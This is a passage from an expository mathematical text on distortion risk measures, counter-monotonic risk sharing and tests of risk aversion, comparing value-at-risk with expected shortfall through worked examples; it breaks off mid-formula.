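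Pseudo-convexity restricts every pair of disjoint events, but with a weighting function it only restricts pairs of numbers. For disjoint events with probabilities p and q, the lower bound W(A∪B) ≥ W(A) + W(B) becomes

g(p+q) ≥ g(p) + g(q) whenever p + q ≤ 1.

The upper bound is W(A∪B) + W(not A) ≤ 1 + W(B). Let p be the probability of A∪B and q the probability of "not A". These two events cover all the states and overlap exactly in B, so B has probability p + q − 1, and the upper bound becomes

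g(p) + g(q) ≤ 1 + g(p+q−1) whenever p + q ≥ 1.

Principi, Wakker and Wang (2023) state the condition in this form in *Antimonotonicity for Preference Axioms*, an earlier version of their paper on anticomonotonicity. They assume that events of every probability exist. With only n equally likely states, the inequalities need to hold only for multiples of 1/n. The four-state weights 0, 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 1, which are pseudo-convex but not convex, are the values of such a g at 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1.

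### The same condition for losses

For losses, the usual counterpart of a Yaari value is a distortion risk measure. Like a Choquet value, it adds up a loss in layers, weighting each layer by h(t), where t is the probability that the loss reaches that layer. A loss of 100 with probability t and nothing otherwise has a risk of 100·h(t). According to Huang (2025), in *Distortion risk measures of sums of two counter-monotonic risks*, the actuary Shaun Wang introduced these measures, using Yaari's idea of a distortion function.

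A person who values payoffs with g measures losses with h(t) = 1 − g(1−t). For g(p) = p², this gives h(t) = 1 − (1−t)². We can check this on X by writing it as the loss −X, which is always at least −100, at least −40 with probability 0.8, and 0 with probability 0.5. Its risk is therefore −100 + 60·h(0.8) + 40·h(0.5) = −100 + 57.6 + 30 = −12.4, which is minus the value of X.

Now let s = 1 − p and t = 1 − q. Putting h into the inequality for p + q ≥ 1 gives

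h(s+t) ≤ h(s) + h(t) whenever s + t ≤ 1,

so h is subadditive. The inequality for p + q ≤ 1 makes g superadditive. Mario Ghossoub, Qinghua Ren and Ruodu Wang, in *Counter-monotonic risk allocations and distortion risk measures*, call h dually subadditive if both conditions hold. They call the event weights ν(A) = h(P(A)) pseudo-concave if

ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) ≤ ν(A) + ν(B)

whenever A and B are disjoint or together cover all the states.

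Subadditivity of h concerns small chances of loss. It requires that a person worry at most twice as much about an 8% chance of losing 100 as about a 4% chance. Superadditivity of g concerns small chances of gain, and requires an 8% chance of winning to be worth at least twice as much as a 4% chance.

### The equivalence and its proof

Ghossoub, Ren and Wang prove that three statements about h are equivalent when events of every probability exist and losses are bounded:

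- Splitting a loss into two counter-monotonic parts never lowers the total risk, so that ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) ≥ ρ(L₁ + L₂) for counter-monotonic L₁ and L₂.
- h is dually subadditive.
- The event weights ν are pseudo-concave.

Suppose the statement about splitting is true. The two test pairs for event weights work here too, with losses of 1 in place of bets. If L₁ and L₂ fall on disjoint events with probabilities s and t, the inequality becomes h(s) + h(t) ≥ h(s+t). If the two events together cover all the states, it becomes h(s) + h(t) ≥ 1 + h(s+t−1), which is the superadditivity of g written in terms of h. So h is dually subadditive. If s and t are the probabilities of A and B, the same two inequalities are the definition of pseudo-concave weights.

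We still need to show that pseudo-concave weights rule out any gain from counter-monotonic splits. Ghossoub, Ren and Wang take this from the theorem of Aouani and colleagues, but for bounded losses the earlier argument for finitely many states is almost enough. We round L₁ and L₂ down to whole cents. The rounded losses still never move in the same direction, and they take only finitely many pairs of values, so that argument applies. Rounding changes the sum by less than 2 cents, and a distortion risk measure never changes by more than the loss does. So the inequality holds for L₁ and L₂ to within 2 cents, and finer rounding makes the error as small as we like.

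### How to check a given function

The quickest check is whether h is concave, or equivalently whether g is convex. A concave h that starts at 0 is subadditive, and a convex g that starts at 0 is superadditive, so a concave h always passes. Wang and Yu recall that h is concave exactly when the measure is coherent. Coherence, which Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999, requires among other things that the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. A measure with a concave h therefore favours every kind of diversification, not just the counter-monotonic kind.

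If h isn't concave, it is worth looking at ratios. If h(t)/t never rises with t, then h is subadditive, because

h(s+t) = s·h(s+t)/(s+t) + t·h(s+t)/(s+t) ≤ h(s) + h(t).

Similarly, if g(p)/p never falls as p increases, then g is superadditive. Principi and colleagues give an example of a g that meets this condition but is not convex. It joins the points below with straight lines.

| p | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
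|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(p) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1 |
| g(p)/p | – | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 1 |

On a straight piece the ratio only rises or only falls, so we only need to compare the corners. The ratio for g never falls. The corners of h are 0.7 at t = 0.1, 0.75 at 0.2, 0.9 at 0.3 and 1 at 1, so its ratios are 7, 3.75, 3 and 1, which never rise. So h is dually subadditive. But g is not convex, because it rises by 0.15 between 0.7 and 0.8 and only by 0.05 between 0.8 and 0.9.

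This dip affects choices between bets that overlap a lot. Suppose two bets each pay 100 with probability 0.8, and both pay with probability 0.7, so at least one pays with probability 0.9. Each bet is worth 25. A blend of half of each pays at least 50 with probability 0.9 and a further 50 with probability 0.7, so it is worth 50·0.3 + 50·0.1 = 20, and the person prefers a single bet. If the bets were independent, at least one would pay with probability 0.96 and both with probability 0.64, so the blend would be worth about 41 and the person would prefer it.

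When the ratios are inconclusive, a computer can check both inequalities on a grid. A step of 1/100 gives 2,500 pairs of positive multiples whose sum is at most 1, so the two inequalities take 5,000 comparisons. Any failure on the grid is a real violation and supplies a test pair. For example, if h(0.08) exceeds 2·h(0.04), the pair is two losses of equal size on disjoint events, each with probability 4%.

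A pass on the grid is conclusive if the function is continuous and made of straight pieces whose corners all lie on the grid. The difference h(s) + h(t) − h(s+t) is then made of flat pieces that meet at grid points, so its lowest value occurs at one of those points. For the g in the table, steps of 0.1 are enough, which leaves 25 pairs to check for each inequality. For other functions, violations can fall between grid points, especially if the grid is coarse or the function jumps.

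### Expected shortfall and value-at-risk

Value-at-risk at level α is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. It has h(t) = 0 for t up to α and h(t) = 1 above α. Expected shortfall at level β averages the value-at-risk over all levels from 0 to β, so it is the average loss in the worst fraction β of cases. Its h(t) is t/β up to β and 1 after that, which is concave, so expected shortfall passes.

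Value-at-risk fails the check at every level strictly between 0 and 1. At 5%, for example, h(0.04) = 0 but h(0.08) = 1. This is why, in the earlier example, two loans that each lose money with probability 4%, but never together, each met a regulator's 5% limit, but their blend exceeded it. If each loan can lose 100, its value-at-risk is 0 and the blend's is 50. Under expected shortfall at 5%, each loan has a risk of 100·0.04/0.05 = 80 and the blend has a risk of 50.

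A coarse grid would miss this failure. With steps of 0.1, value-at-risk at 5% has h = 0 at 0 and h = 1 at every other grid point, which satisfies both inequalities. Steps of 0.05 catch the failure, because h(0.05) = 0 and h(0.10) = 1. Value-at-risk at 5% breaks only one of the two inequalities. Its g is 0 below 0.95 and 1 from there on, and two disjoint events can't both have a probability of 0.95 or more, so g is superadditive. A test that offers only small chances of winning something would therefore not detect the failure.

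Which kind of dependence is dangerous also depends on the measure. The table gives the risk, at the 5% level, of holding both loans in full.

| The loans default | Value-at-risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 100 | 100 |
| Independently | 100 | 103 |
| Always together | 0 | 160 |

*Pairwise counter-monotonicity*, by Jean-Gabriel Lauzier, Liyuan Lin and Ruodu Wang, covers the general case of n bonds that each default with a small probability ε. Defaults that never coincide give the lowest possible expected shortfall. But they give the highest possible value-at-risk if α is strictly between nε/2 and nε, as it is here.

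Value-at-risk is subadditive on many other counter-monotonic pairs. Huang studies two losses, L₁ and L₂, with symmetric, continuous distributions, where L₁ is more spread out than L₂ at every point. The risk of their counter-monotonic sum is the risk of L₁ measured with h plus the risk of L₂ measured with the dual function, 1 − h(1−t). This is because L₁ moves more than L₂, so the total rises and falls with L₁, and the worst states for the total are the best ones for L₂.

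For example, let L₁ and L₂ be counter-monotonic and normally distributed, with means of 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 6. Their values-at-risk at 5% are 16.4 and 9.9. The dual function gives −9.9 for L₂, so the sum has a value-at-risk of 6.6, far below 16.4 + 9.9 = 26.3. For such pairs, Huang's formula implies that the combination is no riskier than its parts as long as the measure puts L₂ at or above its expected value. Almost any cautious measure does so, so bell-shaped losses can't be used to distinguish value-at-risk from expected shortfall, though rare losses that never coincide can.

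### A function that passes only at certainty

The earlier example of the double-cautious model used the function equal to 0 below one half, √(2p−1)/2 from one half up to 1, and 1 at p = 1. It passes both inequalities because double-cautious weights are always pseudo-convex. The ratio check is inconclusive here, because h(t)/t falls at first but rises again just before t = ½.

Suppose two independent bets each pay 1 with probability 0.75. Each is worth √0.5/2, or about 0.35. A blend of half of each pays at least ½ with probability 0.9375 and pays 1 with probability 0.5625. These probabilities have weights of about 0.468 and 0.177, so the blend is worth half their sum, about 0.32, and the person prefers either bet alone.

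Independence isn't special here. The next table keeps each bet's chance of winning at 0.75 and changes only how often the two win together.

| Chance that both win | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.5625 (independent) | 0.65 | 0.75 (same event) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one wins | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9375 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Value of the blend | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The first column is the counter-monotonic pair. The person accepts that blend because it guarantees at least ½, and a guarantee has full weight. If there is even a 1% chance that neither bet wins, the blend loses almost half its value and falls below a single bet. Its value then rises as the bets overlap more. So this person likes a perfect hedge but, among imperfect hedges, prefers the weakest. An experimenter who used a nearly counter-monotonic pair, assuming that small departures do not matter, would reach the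 opposite conclusion from one who used an exact pair.

The jump at certainty causes this behaviour, but a function without a jump can also pass without being convex, as the example from Principi and colleagues shows.

### Splitting a loss among several holders

The inequalities also matter for incentives. Suppose a company must set aside capital for a loss of 100 that happens with probability 8%. It can leave the loss in one place, or split the 8% event into two 4% events and assign each to a different subsidiary, which bears the full 100 if its event happens. The subsidiaries' losses are counter-monotonic and always add up to the original loss. The table gives the total risk before and after the split for five risk measures, assuming both subsidiaries use the same one.

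| Measure | One holder | Two holders, 4% each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 8 | 8 |
| Expected shortfall at 5% | 100 | 160 |
| The square-root function above | 54 | 104 |
| Value-at-risk at 5% | 100 | 0 |
| h(t) = t², a risk-seeking measure | 0.64 | 0.32 |

In general, the split changes the total from 100·h(0.08) to 200·h(0.04). The total falls exactly when h(0.08) > 2·h(0.04), which violates subadditivity. The split doesn't change the company's actual loss, so a regulator who adds up the subsidiaries' requirements would prefer a measure under which such splits don't lower the total.

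The total is also the right quantity to look at when the holders are independent parties. Adding a sure amount to a loss raises its measured risk by that amount, so the holders can shift risk among themselves through fixed payments. If another split lowers the total, some set of payments makes everybody better off. Otherwise the current split is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

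A comonotonic split, such as each holder bearing half of every loss, never changes the sum of the holders' risk measures, because distortion risk measures are additive for comonotonic losses. For other splits, Ghossoub, Ren and Wang prove the following for any number of holders who use the same measure.

| Splits the holders may use | No split lowers the total if and only if |
|---|---|
| Comonotonic | True for every h |
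| Counter-monotonic | h is dually subadditive |
| Any | h is concave |

The square-root function falls between the last two rows. Suppose there are two independent losses of 100, each with probability 0.25. If one holder bears both, the risk is about 135.6. If two holders bear one each, their risks add up to about 129.3. So these holders gain from a split into independent parts, though they could not gain from any counter-monotonic split.

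Prizes work in the same way, but with g in place of h. Suppose a person gives a 5% chance of winning a weight of 0.10 and a 10% chance a weight of 0.15. A 10% chance of 100 is then worth 15 to that person. If two such people split it into separate 5% chances, each share is worth 10 to its holder, or 20 in total, so g isn't superadditive. People often overweight small chances in roughly this way, which is one reason lotteries sell many tickets for one prize.

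### Why three or more parts must be all-or-nothing

Two counter-monotonic payoffs can vary smoothly, with one rising a little whenever the other falls a little, but three cannot all vary this way. Between any two states, at most one payoff can rise, because two that rose would have moved in the same direction. For the same reason, at most one can fall. So however many counter-monotonic payoffs there are, at most two change between any two states.

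Suppose three people receive 30, 0 and 0 in one state and 10, 20 and 0 in another. For the third person's payoff to vary, it must be a different amount c in some third state, and the rule about rises and falls then fixes the other two payoffs.

- If c is above 0, the third person's payoff has risen from both earlier states, so neither of the others can have risen and at most one can have fallen. Compared with "10, 20, 0", the first person gets at most 10. That is a fall from 30 in the other state, so there the second person must stay at 0. Going back to "10, 20, 0", the second person has then fallen, so the first must stay at 10. The payments are 10, 0 and c.
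- If c is below 0, the same reasoning runs the other way, and the payments are 30, 20 and c.

The case of 10, 0 and c is winner-takes-all, because each person has a guaranteed minimum (10, 0 and 0) and in each state one person takes everything above those minimums. The case of 30, 20 and c is loser-takes-all, because each person has a maximum (30, 20 and 0) and in each state one person bears the whole shortfall.

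*Pairwise counter-monotonicity* proves that the structure is general, building on a 1972 result by Giorgio Dall'Aglio. If at least three of the payoffs X₁, …, Xₙ vary, they are counter-monotonic exactly when there are disjoint events A₁, …, Aₙ covering all the states, and fixed amounts m₁, …, mₙ, such that Xᵢ = mᵢ + (S − m) on Aᵢ and Xᵢ = mᵢ elsewhere. S is the sum of the payoffs, m is the sum of the fixed amounts, and S is either always at least m or always at most m. Lottery tickets for a single prize and the rewards of Bitcoin miners competing for the next block both fit this pattern. *Counter-monotonic risk allocations and distortion risk measures* gives the example of spinning a wheel with everyone's name on it to decide who must do an unpopular job.

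A winner-takes-all split limits the possible distributions. Only one person at a time is above their minimum, so the probabilities of being above it add up to at most 1. Three people with equal chances are each at their minimum at least two thirds of the time, so none of them can have a normal distribution or any other continuous one.

The structure also shows why dual subadditivity is the right condition for three or more holders. In a loser-takes-all split of a loss L, holder i bears L on event Aᵢ, apart from fixed amounts that cancel out. At each level x, the holders' chances of losing more than x add up to the chance that L exceeds x. If h is subadditive, the holders' weights at each level add up to at least the weight for L, so the total risk cannot fall. The same argument works for a winner-takes-all split of a gain if g is superadditive. Each half of dual subadditivity therefore rules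 out lowering the total risk through one of the two possible patterns. Conversely, if either half fails, two holders can benefit from the pair of bets that violates it, while any other holders take nothing.

### Value-at-risk holders and the level nα

Splitting a loss can greatly lower the total value-at-risk. At level α, a holder can bear any loss on an event of probability α without raising their value-at-risk. A group of n such holders can therefore split the loss so that losses on events with a total probability of nα don't count towards anyone's value-at-risk. Paul Embrechts, Haiyan Liu and Ruodu Wang proved in 2018 that the lowest total the group can reach is the value-at-risk of the whole loss at level nα.

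To see that they can reach it, suppose that the loss is never negative and can be 0, and that nα is below 1. Cut the worst states, which have total probability nα, into n pieces of probability α. Each of the first n − 1 holders bears the whole loss on one piece and nothing elsewhere, so each has a value-at-risk of 0. The last holder bears the loss in all the remaining states. This loss can exceed the total loss's value-at-risk at level nα only on the last piece, which has probability α, so the last holder's value-at-risk is at most that amount.

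No split can bring the sum of the n holders' values-at-risk below the value-at-risk of the whole loss at level nα. Each holder's loss exceeds that holder's value-at-risk with probability at most α, so the probability that this happens to at least one holder is at most nα. In all other states, the whole loss is at most the sum of the n values-at-risk. The whole loss therefore exceeds that sum with probability at most nα, and the value-at-risk at level nα is by definition the smallest amount for which this holds.

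A loss of 100 with probability 8% gives a single holder at the 5% level a value-at-risk of 100. Two such holders have a combined level of 10%, which exceeds 8%, so they can share the loss in a way that brings their total value-at-risk to 0. At the 3% level, two holders have a combined level of only 6% and cannot get the total below 100, but a third raises the combined level to 9% and the total drops to 0. The danger is unchanged, because one holder still bears the full loss in the 8% of cases where it happens.

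*Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) extends the result to holders who use event weights instead of known probabilities. Each holder's measure is a quantile computed with those weights. The lowest total is another quantile of the same kind, unless the total has no lower limit.

### Holders who differ

So far every holder has used the same measure, but Ghossoub, Ren and Wang (2026), in *Counter-monotonic Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Distortion Risk Measures*, first released in 2024, let holders use different ones. For value-at-risk, the holders' levels add up, so one at 5% and another at 3% reach 8% together. If they share the loss of 100 that has probability 8%, their total measured risk is zero. For expected shortfall, the holder with the highest level should take the whole loss. A holder at 5% measures the risk at 100 and one at 20% measures it at 40, so the lowest total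 is 40.

For other measures, let h be the lowest of the holders' functions at each probability. Ghossoub and colleagues prove that if h is dually subadditive, no counter-monotonic split has a total risk below the risk of the whole loss measured with h. Some comonotonic split always has exactly that total. If one holder's function is the lowest everywhere, giving that holder the entire loss achieves the same total. This split is both comonotonic and counter-monotonic.

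If no holder's function is the lowest at every probability, the holders do best by dividing the loss into layers. Suppose Ann uses h(t) = √t, while Bob uses h(t) = 0.1 + 0.9t for t above 0, which puts 10% of the weight on the worst possible loss and 90% on the expected loss. The loss is at least 100 with probability 0.25, reaches 1,000 with probability 0.0025, and never falls between those two amounts.

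| Who bears the loss | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann bears everything | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Bob bears everything | 0 | 124.5 | 124.5 |
| Bob bears the first 100, Ann the rest | 45 | 32.5 | 77.5 |

Bob minds common losses less than Ann does, and Ann minds very rare ones less than Bob does. Their functions are both concave, so their minimum is also concave, and the theorem then implies that no split brings the total below 77.5. An insurer and a reinsurer divide losses in the same way when the reinsurer covers losses above a fixed amount. Counter-monotonic splits are generally worse than this kind of split for cautious holders with different functions.

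Holders with convex functions, who seek risk, prefer the opposite arrangement. Suppose n of them all use h(t) = t² and divide a loss of 100 that has probability 8%. If no one may profit from the loss, the total risk is lowest when the event is split into n equally likely parts and each holder bears the whole loss in one of them. The total is then 0.64/n. If they may also bet against each other, the total has no lower bound. Two of them who bet 100 on a coin toss each have a risk of 200·¼ − 100 = −50, and doubling the stake doubles the apparent gain.

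Ghossoub, Ren and Wang (2025), in *Optimal Allocations with Distortion Risk Measures and Mixed Risk Attitudes*, study a group with both cautious and risk-seeking holders. When a best split exists and everyone's weighting function is strictly curved, the cautious holders' shares are comonotonic and the risk seekers' shares are counter-monotonic. The problem then reduces to splitting the risk between two representative holders, one for each side.

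Whether the total has a lower limit depends on whether those two can keep lowering it by betting with each other. If the risk seeker uses h(t) = t² and promises to pay 100 when an event with probability 10% happens, the promise adds 100·0.1² = 1 to the risk seeker's risk. A cautious partner with h(t) = √t gives the 10% chance of a gain a weight of 1 − √0.9, so the promise lowers the partner's risk by about 5.1. The total falls by about 4.1, and a stake a thousand times larger lowers it a thousand times as much. Ghossoub and colleagues prove that the total is bounded exactly when no bet like this helps, which means that for every probability, the weight one holder gives to a loss must be at least the weight the other gives to a gain with the same probability.

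A partner who uses expected shortfall at 5% meets the condition, because they give no weight to any gain with a probability of 95% or less, and between 95% and certainty their weight stays below the risk seeker's t². If the two have only a sure amount to share, then no bet between them, however large, lowers their total below that amount.

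## Inferring risk aversion from the combinations accepted

The tests so far rely on a theory of how people value payoffs, either expected utility or Choquet values. Some conclusions about risk aversion hold even when an experimenter has only a record of accepted and refused blends and doesn't know which theory fits the person, or whether any does.

He and colleagues make three assumptions about the person's preference.

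- It is transitive, so if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- It depends only on amounts and their probabilities, so two payoffs with the same distribution are equally valued.
- It has no sudden drops. Suppose every payoff in a sequence is at least as good as X, and the sequence approaches a payoff Z, meaning that the largest gap in any state shrinks to zero. Then Z is at least as good as X.

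They also assume that payoffs are bounded and that events of every probability exist, so an experimenter can always assign the same payoff distribution to the states in a different way. The second assumption limits the results to choices with known probabilities, such as bets on dice.

Earlier results without a decision model needed more, as the table shows.

| | Dekel | Chateauneuf and Lakhnati | He and colleagues |
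|---|---|---|---|
| Must the person be able to rank every pair? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must more money be better? | Yes | Yes | No |
| May a change of tiny probability cause a jump in the ranking? | No | No | Yes, for most results |
| Blends considered | Any number of equally valued payoffs | Any number that combine into a sure amount, or two with the same distribution | Two payoffs, sorted by how they move together |

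The weaker assumptions allow Markowitz's mean-variance rule and rules that rank payoffs by a quantile, as Value-at-Risk does. Dekel had shown that a person who accepts every blend of equally valued payoffs is strongly risk averse. An experimenter would want to know how much of this conclusion still holds when the person has faced only some kinds of pairs.

### Counter-monotonic payoffs with the same distribution

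A person who accepts every blend of two counter-monotonic payoffs with the same distribution is weakly risk averse. The proof repeatedly averages a payoff with a reversed copy of itself until only its mean is left.

Suppose X pays 0, 0 and 3 in three equally likely states, so its mean is 1. The reversed copy pays 3, 0 and 0. The two are counter-monotonic and equally valued, so the person likes a combination of half of each at least as much as X. This combination pays 1.5, 0 and 1.5.

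Reversing this blend gives the same blend, so we first sort its payments into 0, 1.5, 1.5. The sorted version has the same distribution, so the person values it equally, but reversing it gives a different payoff. We can therefore repeat the step.

| Round | Sorted payoff | Reversed copy | Half of each | Range of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.75, 1.5, 0.75 | 0.75 |
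| 3 | 0.75, 0.75, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.125, 0.75, 1.125 | 0.375 |

The mean stays at 1, while the range starts at 3 and halves in each round. After ten rounds the range is about 0.003, so every payment is within 0.003 of 1. Each blend is at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity all of them are at least as good as X. The blends' payments approach 1 in every state, so by the third assumption a certain payment of 1 is also at least as good as X.

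For a general payoff, the sorted version is Q(U) and the reversed copy is Q(1−U), as in the earlier construction of test pairs. Averaging the two at least halves the range each time. Let m be the payoff's median. The sorted version pays at most m in the lower half of the states and at least m in the upper half, and the reversed copy does the opposite. So in every state, one amount lies between the minimum and m, and the other between m and the maximum. Their average lies between (minimum + m)/2 and (m + maximum)/2, which are half the old range apart.

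The proof uses only half-and-half blends, and the person never has to compare a payoff with its mean. The proof also shows where to look for a violation, since anyone who strictly prefers X to a sure 1 must reject at least one blend in the chain. The gambler with squared utility rejects the blend in the first round, because X has an expected utility of 3 and the blend has only 1.5.

The chain also detects a person who isn't risk averse but accepts every blend of two equally valued payoffs that removes all the risk. This person, from the earlier example of Yaari's theory, gives chances of one third and two thirds weights of 0.4 and 0.6. They value X at 3·0.4 = 1.2, more than its mean, and the first blend in the chain at 1.5·0.6 = 0.9, so they refuse that blend.

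### Reaching the mean in one step

A single blend of more than two payoffs can reach the mean. Suppose three tickets pay (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) across three equally likely states. They have the same distribution, and a third of each pays 1 for certain, so a person who accepts all sure blends must find 1 at least as good as any of the tickets. Chateauneuf and Lakhnati use this method to show that sure diversification implies weak risk aversion. For a payoff with n equally likely amounts, they rotate the amounts across the states to make n copies and blend them equally. Continuity extends the result to other bounded payoffs.

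They also prove the reverse. Suppose a weakly risk-averse person values several payoffs equally, and a blend of them pays an amount a for certain, but the person strictly prefers each payoff to a. Because the person is weakly risk-averse, the mean of each payoff is at least as good as the payoff, and so strictly better than a. Since more money is better, every mean is larger than a. But the weighted average of the means is the mean of the blend, which is a, so this is impossible.

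Sure diversification is therefore exactly as strong as weak risk aversion. Accepting blends of counter-monotonic payoffs with the same distribution is stronger, since a weakly risk-averse person can refuse some of them. He and colleagues give the example of a person who values a payoff at

mean − Var·|2 − Var|,

where Var is the payoff's variance. The penalty is never negative, so no payoff is worth more than its mean. X has a variance of 2, so its penalty is zero and it is worth 1. The first blend in the chain has a variance of ½, so it is worth 1 − ½·1.5 = 0.25, and the person refuses it. The next two blends are worth about 0.77 and 0.94. The value drops sharply at first and then climbs back towards 1, so the sure mean is as good as X even though the steps in between are worse.

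This rule also values a coin toss for 10 or nothing at 5 − 25·23 = −570, so a person who follows it prefers a certain 0 to a free chance of winning 10. The conclusion does not depend on such strange behaviour. Suppose a person follows Yaari's theory and gives a chance of one third a weight of 0.3 and a chance of two thirds a weight of 0.4. If no weight exceeds its probability, this person is weakly risk averse and always likes more money at least as much as less. X is worth 0.9 to them and the first blend is worth 0.6, so they refuse the blend too.

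### Exchangeable payoffs

Accepting counter-monotonic blends is not enough to show strong risk aversion. He and colleagues derive this from Aouani and colleagues' work on Choquet values. For example, a person who uses the earlier piecewise-linear weighting function, which passes the dual subadditivity check but is not convex, accepts every counter-monotonic blend of equally valued payoffs. But if two bets each pay 100 with probability 0.8 and both win with probability 0.7, this person values each bet at 25 and a blend of half of each at only 20.

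The blend pays 100 with probability 0.7, 50 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.1. Replacing the 50 with a fair coin toss for 100 or nothing gives 100 with probability 0.8, the same distribution as a single bet. So a single bet is a mean-preserving spread of the blend, and this person prefers the single bet.

The two bets are exchangeable because the first is as likely to be the only winner as the second. He and colleagues prove that a person accepts every blend of two exchangeable payoffs exactly when they are strongly risk averse. Exchangeable pairs are of practical interest because they include similar assets that share a source of risk.

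Dekel's comparison of blends with draws implies that strongly risk-averse people accept these blends. They like a blend at least as much as a draw between its parts, and a draw between two payoffs with the same distribution also has that distribution.

The proof in the other direction applies the halving method to noise. If Y is a mean-preserving spread of X, then Y has the same distribution as X plus noise that averages zero whatever X turns out to be. Two copies of Y can share the same X, with the noise for each value of X sorted upwards in one copy and downwards in the other. Swapping the copies only reverses the order of the noise, so they are exchangeable. Combining half of each gives X plus noise with at most half the original range. Repeating the step shrinks the noise towards zero, so X is at least as good as Y. If X can take infinitely many values, He and colleagues first replace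 it with its averages over small intervals.

In the example with the two bets, X is the blend. The noise adds or subtracts 50 when X pays 50 and is zero otherwise. The two copies with opposite noise are the two overlapping bets, and averaging them removes all the noise in one round.

Chateauneuf and Lakhnati had already proved the equivalence for all pairs with the same distribution, by moving money between states. If Y pays 20 in one state and 100 in another that is equally likely, moving 20 from the better state to the worse one gives 40 and 80. This blends 75 percent of Y with 25 percent of a copy that pays 100 in the first state and 20 in the second. A finite number of such transfers turns any payoff over equally likely states into any less spread-out payoff with the same mean. In each transfer, the payoff and its copy are exchangeable, because swapping them only relabels two equally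 likely states.

Dekel's proof rotates payments, as in the example with three tickets, but only within one part of the state space. In each state outside that part, all the copies pay the same amount, so blending them replaces one risky component with its mean and leaves the rest of the risk unchanged. Doing this with every possible component gives strong risk aversion.

### Equally valued payoffs with different means

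A strongly risk-averse person accepts every blend of two payoffs with the same distribution, but can still refuse a blend of two equally valued payoffs. For example, the person who values a payoff at its mean minus the fourth root of its variance values a sure 1 and an even chance of 1 or 3 at 1 each, as before, but values half of each at about 0.79. A sure amount is counter-monotonic with every payoff, so this person refuses a counter-monotonic blend.

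The refused blend pays 1 or 2, so it is never worse than the sure 1 and may be better. An experimenter is unlikely to meet somebody who turns down free money in this way, but the counterexample doesn't depend on this behavior.

The person in Chateauneuf and Lakhnati's earlier example always prefers more money, and values a risk by its average concave utility plus a bonus for a higher mean. X pays 4 on heads and 0 on tails, and Y pays 2 on heads and 1 on tails. The person values them equally and refuses to blend them. X and Y are comonotonic, but we can swap Y's payoffs so that it pays 1 on heads and 2 on tails. This leaves its value unchanged and makes the pair counter-monotonic. With the same numbers as before, a blend of 80 percent X and 20 percent new Y pays 3.4 on heads and 0.4 on tails. Its average utility is 0.125 higher than X's and its bonus is 0.2 lower, so the person refuses it.

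The difference in means explains the refusal. X has a mean of 2 and Y has a mean of 1.5, so the blend gives up some of X's mean in return for less risk. Strong risk aversion concerns only pairs in which one payoff is a spread of the other, and these always have the same mean, so it does not determine how much of the mean the person will give up for safety, or whether that amount changes as the blend moves from X to Y. Conversely, a person can accept all counter-monotonic blends without being strongly risk averse, because pairs that overlap, such as the two bets with an 80 percent chance of winning, are not counter-monotonic.

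Dekel found an extra condition that closes the first of these gaps. If a strongly risk-averse person also never finds a draw worse than both of the payoffs in it, that person accepts every blend. In the example, a draw that gives X with probability 0.8 and Y with probability 0.2 has an average utility of 1.05 and a mean of 1.9, so it is worth 0.15 less than X. The blend is worth 0.075 more than the draw, because it is less risky, but still 0.075 less than X. Strong risk aversion ensures that the blend is at least as good as the draw, but not that the draw is as good as X.

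An experimenter can test the two parts separately. Failing the test with draws does not show that a person would reject some blend. In another of Dekel's examples, a person dislikes some draws but is risk averse enough to accept every blend. This cannot happen under expected utility, because people are then indifferent to draws between equally valued risks.

### Comonotonic payoffs

Accepting comonotonic blends is evidence about risk aversion only if the experimenter assumes a theory such as expected utility. He and colleagues consider people who value a payoff at a weighted average of its quantiles, with more weight on higher ones. For example, one such person values a payoff at the expected value of the better of two independent tries. This person values the heads bet at 75, because the chance of winning at least once in two tries is three quarters.

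Blending comonotonic payoffs averages their quantiles, so this person values any such blend of equally valued payoffs the same as the payoffs themselves. But they strictly prefer any mean-preserving spread to the original payoff, and so any risky payoff to its mean. They value half the heads bet plus half the tails bet at only 50.

Refusing a comonotonic blend isn't informative about risk aversion either, since the strongly risk-averse person in the bonus example refuses one. Two comonotonic payoffs with the same distribution are the same payoff, so blending them tests nothing.

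### Independent payoffs

Independent payoffs are easier to produce in a laboratory, for instance with two dice. Blending them repeatedly also brings a payoff closer to its mean, but only by making payoffs far from the mean less likely, without shrinking the range. If two independent copies of X each pay 3 with probability 1/3 and nothing otherwise, then half of each pays 3 with probability 1/9, 1.5 with probability 4/9 and nothing with probability 4/9. After three rounds, the blend is the average of eight independent copies, and it still pays 3 with probability 1/6,561 and nothing with probability 0.04.

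A person who cares about extremely unlikely outcomes may therefore never come to prefer the mean. The person described earlier, who ranks payoffs by their best possible outcome, is indifferent to every blend of equally valued independent payoffs. But they never consider a payoff worse because it is more spread out, and they value a one-in-a-million chance of 100 as highly as a certain 100.

Chateauneuf and Lakhnati assume a stronger form of continuity, which excludes this person. Under it, two payoffs whose amounts stay within fixed limits count as close if the probability that they differ noticeably is tiny. With this assumption, He and colleagues prove that a person who accepts every blend of two independent payoffs with the same distribution is weakly risk averse. The proof uses the law of large numbers, by which the average of more and more independent copies of a payoff approaches its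 mean.

Even without stronger continuity, a person who accepts all independent blends cannot strictly prefer every mean-preserving spread. If two independent payoffs have the same distribution and are not constant, each is a proper spread of their blend, so someone with that preference would refuse the blend. They could still accept all comonotonic blends.

Accepting independent blends does not establish strong risk aversion, even with stronger continuity and even if the payoffs have different distributions. In an example by He and colleagues, which we restate here for payoffs, the value of X is

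−ln( E[e^(−2X)] / E[e^(−X)] ),

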